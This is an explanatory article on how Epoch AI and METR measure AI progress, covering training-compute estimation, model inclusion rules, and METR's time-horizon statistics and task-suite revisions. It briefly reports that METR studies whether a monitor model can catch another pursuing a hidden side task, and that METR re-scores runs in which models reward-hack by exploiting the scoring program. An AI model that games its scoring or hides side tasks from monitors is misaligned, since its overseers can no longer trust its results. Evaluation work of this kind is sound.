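# How organizations that measure AI trends, such as Epoch AI and METR, influence what counts as AI progress

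## Why do forecasts from AI's own trends depend on who does the measuring?

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence try to predict when computer systems will match people at most intellectual work, and how quickly the world will change as a result. Some compare AI with the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. Others distrust those comparisons and instead extrapolate from AI's own trends, such as the steady growth over many years in the computing used to train AI systems or in the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. A handful of organizations measure these trends, and the best-known series come from two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR.

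*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast based on METR's measurements. In January 2026, the leading system on METR's tests was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. That task length had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate would have reached somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra made a higher median forecast of 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster than earlier ones. Seven weeks later, the forecast already looked too low because METR had estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

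All the measurements in that story, and the unit Cotra used for the prediction, come from METR. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, so METR could not have used those tasks to determine whether it was right.

A model is a program made of a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training until the program does well at predicting text or some other task. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In reinforcement learning, usually a later stage of training, the model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A language model on its own only produces text, so engineers add a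 scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it continue for many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline is people's measured performance on the same tasks.

### The suppliers

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Their 2022 paper *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* covered the training compute of more than 100 models. It did well enough that they set up a formal organization, which Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates to April of that year. The founders planned to gather data on two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate from them. This method no longer relied on historical comparison, but Epoch AI's announcement still used one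 to define the "transformative" AI it wanted to forecast, as systems that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did.

The database behind that first paper now covers over 3,500 models, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI also keeps databases of AI chips, data centers and investment, and it runs its own tests of new models. It built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale of ability.

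METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, before becoming a separate nonprofit. It is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West, introduced the measure. The paper put the best models of the day at around 110 minutes and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes experiments on whether one model can catch another pursuing a hidden side task, and trials of how much AI speeds up programmers.

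The time-horizon chart has reached the widest audience. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists have taken the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, people worried about AI safety have taken it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. The chart measures none of these outcomes, since its tasks come from programming and AI research.

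Forecasters can also get data from organizations other than Epoch AI and METR. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, named three that do similar work: Our World in Data, which publishes data on important world trends; the AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI data from Stanford University; and Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models. These organizations are not fully independent of one another. Epoch AI lists the AI Index among its partners, and METR is partnering with the AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* republishes METR's figures, so a forecaster who finds the same curve on both nonprofits' websites has found only one measurement.

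### Four choices behind a trend line

If a quantity starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *T* months, then after *t* months it reaches *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling covers the same distance, this growth forms a straight line whose slope depends only on *T*. The forecaster estimates *h*₀ and *T* from past systems and solves for the date when the quantity reaches a chosen level. But someone must first choose which systems to include, what quantity to plot, in what unit, and which people to use as the standard of comparison.

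A trend depends first on which systems are included. Epoch AI flags a model as notable if, for example, it improved on the state of the art, drew over 1,000 citations or had a million monthly users. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. A line through the frontier models follows the largest training runs, while a line through the notable models also includes small ones that mattered for some other reason, so there is no reason to expect the two slopes to agree.

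METR plots only the best model at any given time, and the doubling time it finds depends a good deal on the starting year. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Rein, a METR researcher, recalled that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used roughly that year's models and gave a doubling time of four months. Adding models back to 2019 raised it to seven months. Rein put the best models' time horizon at about two hours in September 2025. A month of human work is about 167 hours, or 6.4 doublings away, which AI would reach in mid-2029 at seven months per doubling or late 2027 at four. Rein leaned toward the faster figure, with very low confidence, and called it "pretty sketchy" to fit separate trends to 10 or 15 points.

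Forecasters make the same choice when they use the series. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used doubling times of about 210 days for the whole record, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but said there was too little data to be sure. Both Greenblatt and Cotra are now on METR's staff, so some of the people who extend the trend work for the organization that measures it.

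Training compute is convenient to plot because almost every model has at least a rough figure for it. But compute is an input, and a model trained with ten times as much is not necessarily ten times as able. Measuring ability requires tests. Models do badly on a new benchmark at first, but developers improve them until the best ones score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. Before the time horizon, Rein said, people compared the easy benchmarks of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judged by eye that there had been a lot of progress. METR wanted a single vertical axis that would cover the whole period.

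METR's time-horizon chart is based mostly on software tasks. Rein told AXRP that this is because METR worries most about AI that speeds up AI research, developers concentrate on programming, and a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, a point that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) takes from *MIT Technology Review*. The tasks that are easiest to chart are therefore also the ones on which developers can most easily train their models, so a trend based on them may rise faster than AI ability in general.

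METR has begun to widen its range of tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's and METR's scales with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps this large suggest that the choice of tasks can matter more than any detail of the statistics.

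Human working time is also only one possible unit of difficulty. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, suggested others, including a rating from one to ten, the years of education a task requires, and the share of people who succeed at it. Rein replied that METR had looked at some alternatives but certainly not all of them. The choice of unit affects the shape of the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If that is right, a steady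 doubling time in hours need not mean a steady pace of improvement, and a model that passes through the 2-to-30-minute range will appear to improve suddenly.

METR's time horizons also depend on which people it times. Rein pointed out that METR could have timed random passers-by, but the results would not have been very informative because such people do not do this work. METR instead hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task without prior context, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

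Measuring human task times differently would not necessarily change the trend. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move up without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern across several treatments of the human data. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task difficulty, however, would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check for this.

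### Same goods and same systems

All four choices are measurement conventions, meaning that the data alone don't determine what to include, how to count or what to compare with. METR has good reasons for several of its conventions, but the choice of systems also introduces an assumption that is easy to miss.

A price index illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a telephone cost $500 last year and this year's model costs $600. If the two are the same good, the price of telephones has risen by 20%. If the new one has a better camera and a longer battery life, some of the extra $100 pays for a better product, and the true rise is smaller, perhaps zero. The prices alone don't show whether the two telephones are the same good, so the statistician has to judge, and the measured rate of inflation depends on that judgment.

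Anyone who draws a trend through several AI systems judges that they are alike enough for a trend in some to be evidence about others. The earliest model on METR's chart is GPT-2, from 2019, which could continue a piece of text and do little else. One of the easiest tasks is to say which of a few files probably contains a password. Rein thought METR had scored GPT-2 on such questions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, though he was not certain of the exact procedure. Recent models work inside a scaffold that lets them run commands and correct themselves over many steps. GPT-2 "totally flops" in that setting, Rein told AXRP, so a perfectly direct comparison is impossible and METR had to use a different method for it. METR plots both kinds of result on one trend line, and the seven-month doubling time depends on including both.

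There are reasons to put the two systems on one line. Both are language models, and human working time gives a common measure for very different tasks. The points also line up well, which surprised Rein, who had expected the decisions of individual companies to be too haphazard to produce a steady trend. But the line appears only after someone has chosen the tasks, the unit and the systems, so its straightness cannot by itself justify those choices. Extending the line to 2030 also assumes that systems nobody has built yet will belong on it. A measurer who puts two systems on one line therefore needs to argue that they belong there.

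## How does Epoch AI decide which models and how much compute to count?

Epoch AI's longest-running series tracks the training compute of AI models over time. To add a data point, its staff must decide whether a model belongs in the database and which labels it gets, and then find out how many operations its training took. Companies rarely publish that number, so Epoch AI usually estimates it.

### Entry and labels

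Epoch AI's database has loose conditions for entry. *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation, requires reliable evidence that a model existed and mattered to machine learning. The model must also learn rather than follow a fixed procedure, and someone must have trained it. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, qualifies although it has no paper of its own, but a historically important study of similar systems doesn't because it was entirely theoretical.

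The database has far more recent models than old ones. In June 2026 it contained 1,801 language models from 2018 onward, 131 from 2010 to 2018, and only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Staff took most of the oldest entries from textbooks and reviews, which tend to cover successes. A long trend line therefore begins with mostly famous models and includes many more ordinary ones in recent years, unless the analyst filters them out.

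The usual filter is the label "notable". A model earns it in any of these ways:

- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- over a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest;
- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff.

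Best performance usually means a result on a recognized benchmark. A benchmark is recognized if it has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a peer-reviewed publication. Epoch's staff can also accept other evidence. They counted GraphCast, a weather model, because its developers had compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database.

The cost rule matters most for a compute trend because it adds models to the sample for using a lot of training compute, and analysts then use that sample to measure how fast compute is growing. An obscure model from 2025 gets in only if it was expensive to train. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI also prefers the one that used the most compute. These rules are useful for following the largest projects, but a trend fitted to notable models doesn't describe the typical AI model.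 When Epoch AI projected how many future models would exceed various compute thresholds, it warned that its counts were probably too low for thresholds far below the largest models, because smaller models are less likely to qualify as notable or to have public documentation.

Epoch AI applies the "frontier" label based on training compute alone, so a model could beat every rival on every test and still miss the top ten if its developer trained it with less compute. The ranking also depends on Epoch AI's compute estimates. Epoch AI can't rank a model without an estimate, and an estimate that is too high can push another model out of the top ten.

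Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if it took more than 10²³ operations to train, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models above this threshold in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. Another 94 had probably exceeded it, but Epoch AI could not confirm their compute. A fixed threshold works well for counting models but badly for measuring how fast compute is growing. Only extreme projects exceeded it in 2017, but many middling ones did by 2024, so the average compute of models above the threshold grows more slowly than the compute of the largest models.

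### How the rules changed

The lower bar of 1,000 citations comes from earlier documentation. In the 2022 paper on three eras of compute, every model had to advance the state of the art and also meet at least one test of notability, such as 1,000 citations or historical importance. Models from 2020 onward were too new for such tests, so the authors used their own judgment. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, kept the 1,000 citations but made advancing the state of the art only one of four ways to qualify. Epoch AI had added training cost as a criterion by October 2024 and has since raised the citation bar to 5,000. The three entries in its *Changelog*, from June 2024 to July 2025, don't mention the new citation bar, though the May 2025 entry records that Epoch AI clarified its criterion for frontier models.

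Raising the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 could change the measured growth rate in compute, because the models it removes are unlikely to be spread evenly over the years. It removes models with citation counts between those numbers unless they qualify in some other way. Many old models can stay in as historically significant, and the newest have had little time to collect even 1,000 citations, so the losses probably fall mostly on well-cited, low-compute models from the years in between. If the removed models were spread evenly and used less compute than the rest, the trend line would move up but keep the same slope.

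Suppose compute grows from 10¹⁷ to 10²³ operations in ten years, so that it increases fourfold each year and doubles every six months. If a new rule for which models to count removes those that used little compute near the end of the period, and this raises that end of the trend line threefold, the doubling time falls to 5.6 months. If the rule raises the early end threefold instead, the doubling time rises to 6.5 months. Over four years, the same shifts would give doubling times of 5.0 and 7.5 months. A trend fitted only to recent years is therefore much more sensitive to the rules than one fitted to a longer period.

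The direction of the effect is also hard to guess. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expected in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that adding more of the less-cited models would shorten the doubling time in recent years, because the largest models had been growing more slowly than the others. By that reasoning, a stricter inclusion rule would lengthen it. Finding out would require fitting the trend line under both rules.

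The sample of models can change even if Epoch AI keeps the same citation threshold. Citations accumulate, so a 2023 model that falls short today may qualify next year. Epoch AI also switched its source of citation counts from Google Scholar to Semantic Scholar after Google Scholar stopped allowing automated queries.

### Estimating compute

When a developer reports a model's training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations from the design of the model and the amount of training data, following the method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in the model) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which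 costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If developers pass the same data through a model more than once, each pass counts. Some models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts, so only the active parts count.

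Epoch AI's other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that the larger version of ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed that a large company in 2020 would have used a 16-bit number format, in which the V100 can do 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilization of 30%, that gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. At 50%, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10²². The number format can matter more. MedBERT took one V100 a week to train, but its developers did not report the format, and Epoch AI reckons that this alone could change the estimate fourfold.

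If a company reveals neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the unknown model's score. Epoch AI says that such estimates should not be used to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, because they already assume that relationship. The method also assumes that the unknown model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the others. If a developer has found a way to reach the same scores with a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times the true figure.

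Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by how uncertain they are. It aims for a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. For a speculative estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that range runs from about 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, nearly a thousandfold difference. GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of its hardware and training time.

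If errors of this size are independent, they distort a trend less than one might expect, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel across dozens of models. To account for such errors, Sevilla and colleagues in 2022 multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two, refitted the line 1,000 times and reported the spread of results. This method works for independent errors but can't detect a mistake that many estimates share, such as assuming too high a utilization for every recent model.

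Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, and this affects the compute figure for even a perfectly documented model. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and sometimes 8-bit ones, which are less precise but let the same chip do more operations per second. Part of the growth in counted operations therefore comes from making each operation simpler. Epoch AI could have made low-precision operations count for less, but it would then have had to decide how much less.

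The other convention concerns later training. The 2024 guide defined training compute as pretraining, the first long stage of training on text, plus fine-tuning, any further training of the resulting model. The current documentation records fine-tuning in a separate column and defines it broadly enough to cover any distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model fits that definition. Recording fine-tuning separately made little difference when the later stages were short, but if a developer shifts compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the main column could show no growth in its training compute.

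### Three eras, several growth rates

The 2022 paper shows how much the choice of models can matter even when everyone uses the same data. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and divided the history of machine learning into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, about as fast as computer chips were improving. From 2010, as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, compute doubled about every six months. They also saw a separate group of very large models from late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Training compute for these models started about a hundred times above the existing trend and doubled about every ten months.

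To form these groups, the authors measured how far each model's compute was above or below the average for models published around the same time. They dropped five models that had used unusually little compute, often from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. Models from 2016 onward that had used unusually much went into the large-scale group, a label that was relative then but has a fixed threshold of 10²³ in the later database. In both cases, the authors decided which points to set apart by looking at the chart, then chose numerical cut-offs that would select those points.

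Researchers who choose a cut-off after seeing the data risk finding the pattern they were looking for. The authors disclosed that they had chosen theirs this way, and they tried other cut-offs for the large-scale group. The group's doubling time stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months, so the exact cut-off hardly matters. The paper's results show that whether to split the models at all matters much more. The yearly growth in the last column is calculated from the doubling time.

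| Models included | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5× |
| All | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| All | 2016 to 2022 | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| All except large-scale | 2016 to 2022 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Large-scale only | 2016 to 2022 | 10.7 months | 2.2× |
| Language models only | 2009 to 2022 | 4.8 months | 5.7× |

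Extending the large-scale line for five years gives a 49-fold increase in compute, compared with about 1,150-fold for the other models' line. The researchers had only 19 large-scale models for those years and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. The 95% interval for the large-scale models' doubling time runs from 7.9 to 25.6 months.

Individual models can also change the result. The authors fitted another line through only the models that set a new record for compute. When this line includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two later versions of the Go program, the paper's text gives a doubling time of one year from 2015 to 2022, but its table gives 8.5 months. Without them, the table gives 7.5 months. The two programs used so much compute for their time that they raised the early end of the line and left fewer records for later models to set.

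Earlier researchers had reached very different estimates of how fast training compute was growing. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov later extended their data and found that growth had slowed sharply, with a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to the years Amodei and Hernandez had covered, they found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. To explain the difference from Lyzhov's result, they suggested that either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or Amodei and Hernandez had mixed two trends, because a few rich companies had begun to spend far more than anyone else.

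The researchers preferred two trends to one, partly because a single trend had not predicted what happened after 2017 and partly because spending had changed so much. They cite estimates that training AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million. But they also listed 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, and said that without inside knowledge it was hard to tell whether the largest projects were a separate category or a continuation of the old trend. They couldn't determine this from the compute figures, so they had to judge which models were the same kind of project before they could calculate a growth rate.

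### What an overestimate hides

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check public estimates of training compute. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of ability, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that some models had used far less compute and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

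The disclosure seems to cover all stages of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. If so, an estimate above 10²⁶ for the pretraining alone of one of these models would be even further off than it looks.

A reply to that post shows how such an error can arise. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of training, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using 8-bit numbers and the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers. Most chips perform half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so the two changes together would cut the total to a quarter. Even with the right number of chips, an outsider who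 assumed the wrong number format could have been off by a factor of two.

A fourfold error is well within the range Epoch AI gives for a speculative estimate. Kaplan adds that the errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging over many models won't remove them. If Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, as McCandlish believes, estimates of its compute from benchmark scores would be especially prone to such one-sided errors.

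An overestimate of compute usually leads to an underestimate of algorithmic progress, which is the yearly improvement in what developers can get from the same amount of compute. Suppose models improve each year by as much as a 24-fold increase in compute would have achieved with unchanged methods. If compute really grew fourfold, better methods must account for the remaining factor of six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated a yearly gain of about that size. But if the compute estimates were right at the start and four times too high two years later, compute really grew only twofold a year, and better methods must account for a factor of 12. If every estimate had been four times too high from the beginning, the growth rate would be correct and the inferred progress would not change. So whether the error has grown matters more than its size, and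 Kaplan's statement does not establish whether it has.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with ability scores from Artificial Analysis. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while earlier work had found a fall of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The analysis counts improvements in later training, and it fits its trend only to the models that reached each level with the least compute. If Epoch AI underestimated a model's compute, that model would look efficient and could be included by mistake, while an efficient Claude model whose compute was overestimated could be left out. Such errors could push the result up or down.

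Kaplan's statement is compatible with Epoch AI's compute trend. In October 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest models to pass 10²⁶ operations in 2024 or 2025 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Other companies' models may have passed that level, and Nesov expects that Anthropic's own largest models, Mythos and Fable, did too. But if some of the most able models of 2026 needed less, forecasters can no longer use the compute of the largest training runs to judge the ability of the best models.

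Missing data may now be a bigger problem than wrong estimates. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) reports that half of the models in an Our World in Data compute chart, which uses Epoch AI's figures, have no estimate. Almost none of the past year's leading models have one. Epoch AI can still track how much companies spend. In the Epoch AI data insight *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. These sums also cover experiments and running models for customers, so they can't show how much compute went into any one model. The companies know that figure, and Ritchie argues that they could publish it immediately, since they already have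 to calculate it for regulators.

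## How does METR turn test results into a time horizon?

Outsiders can't find out how much compute went into most leading models, but they can test what those models do. METR gives a model tasks, having measured or estimated how long each one takes a human, and records which ones the model completes. It then fits a curve of success against task length and uses the curve to estimate the model's time horizon.

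### Tasks and runs

From January 2026 until its update that November, METR used a suite of 228 tasks from three sources. The count for each source comes from Alexander Barry's note on the statistics for METR. HCAST, the largest, has 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, including most of the suite's tasks that take a person between a minute and 16 hours. RE-Bench has five machine learning research problems where the aim is to make something perform as well as possible. Each should take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called SWAA, are small steps in software work that take a person a minute at most. METR needs them to measure the time horizons of early models such as GPT-2, which are only seconds long.

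A task must be one coherent piece of work with a result that a computer can check. METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. Debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault, is a better example of a long task. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original paper, wrote for METR that the staff mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years. This keeps the suite useful for longer, but Kwa acknowledges that it may bias the selection of tasks. If the staff tend to pick long tasks that look within reach of AI, those tasks will be easier for models than long tasks in general, and the measured horizons will be too long.

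METR first tries a model on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and re-score the runs where they find it. The human time for each task comes from people who completed it, or from an estimate if METR has no usable times.

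### From passes and fails to hours

For each model separately, METR assumes that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance that the model completes a task and *t* is the task's human time in minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Since log₂(1) is zero, *α* is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by *β*.

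At the 50% horizon the log-odds are zero, so *β* × log₂(*t*) = *α*, and therefore

50% horizon = 2^(*α*/*β*)

At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure. The log-odds are then ln 4, or about 1.386, which gives

80% horizon = 2^((*α* − 1.386)/*β*)

For example, a model with *α* = 4.2 and *β* = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2⁷ = 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 2^(2.814/0.6) = 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. It would have a 65% chance of success on a 64-minute task and a 35% chance on a 256-minute task, so its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer.

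METR's software finds the *α* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Many tasks are close variants of one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To calculate the confidence interval, the software repeatedly draws families, tasks and runs at random from the data and refits the curve. The interval shows how much the horizon might have changed with a different selection of similar tasks.

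METR's first time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, writing for METR, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

More runs would not help much, because a model that completes a task once usually completes it again. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all models. If runs were independent, about 60% of model-and-task pairs would have had all passes or all fails, but 83% did. A 50% horizon therefore reflects the share of tasks a model can do at least as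 much as its reliability on any one task.

The 80% horizon adds less information than it seems to. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the results on short tasks and long tasks separately. If a new model does better than its predecessor on long tasks and equally well on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter. A flatter curve can fall to 80% at a shorter task length, so the better model may have the shorter 80% horizon.

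METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. For the model in the example, the formula would give 38 seconds, but this depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every 99% horizon at zero.

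METR also warns against several common misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model works on its own for two hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't cover every kind of two-hour task, because horizons in other fields can be far longer or shorter. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can take over jobs with an eight-hour day, because METR's tasks have clearer instructions and more easily checked results than most jobs do. Kwa adds that some work is worth handing over only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

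### How the trend changed with the tasks

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. The seven-month doubling time comes from version 1.0, which METR published in March 2025 with 170 tasks.

By the end of that year, the suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. METR therefore released version 1.1 in January 2026, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the instructions or human times of 53 others. The suite now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute, which changed some models' scores slightly.

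METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. The estimate for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The models had not changed, but the trend line became steeper because the older models' estimates fell and the newer models' rose. The growth rates below are calculated from METR's doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.0 | Growth per year, 1.1 |
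|---|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6× | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× | 17× |

The new tasks provide less support for the long-run doubling time than they appear to, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Both versions of the trend line use the old estimates for these three models, which strongly influence its slope because they are at the far end. The comparison since 2023 is more informative. The new doubling time of 131 days is only just inside version 1.0's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share 155 tasks.

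METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It accepted this "slight change in the quantity being estimated" because it considered the new suite better overall. Most of the models are the same in both calculations, but the tasks changed, so the drop from 109 days to 89 doesn't mean that AI progress sped up in January 2026.

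A statistical mistake had also affected the slope. METR's software penalized steep curves, a common technique called regularization, and the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too flat. If a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened the horizons of strong models. It tended to shorten those of weak ones. Together these errors made growth look somewhat faster than it was. METR corrected the mistake on March 3, 2026, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

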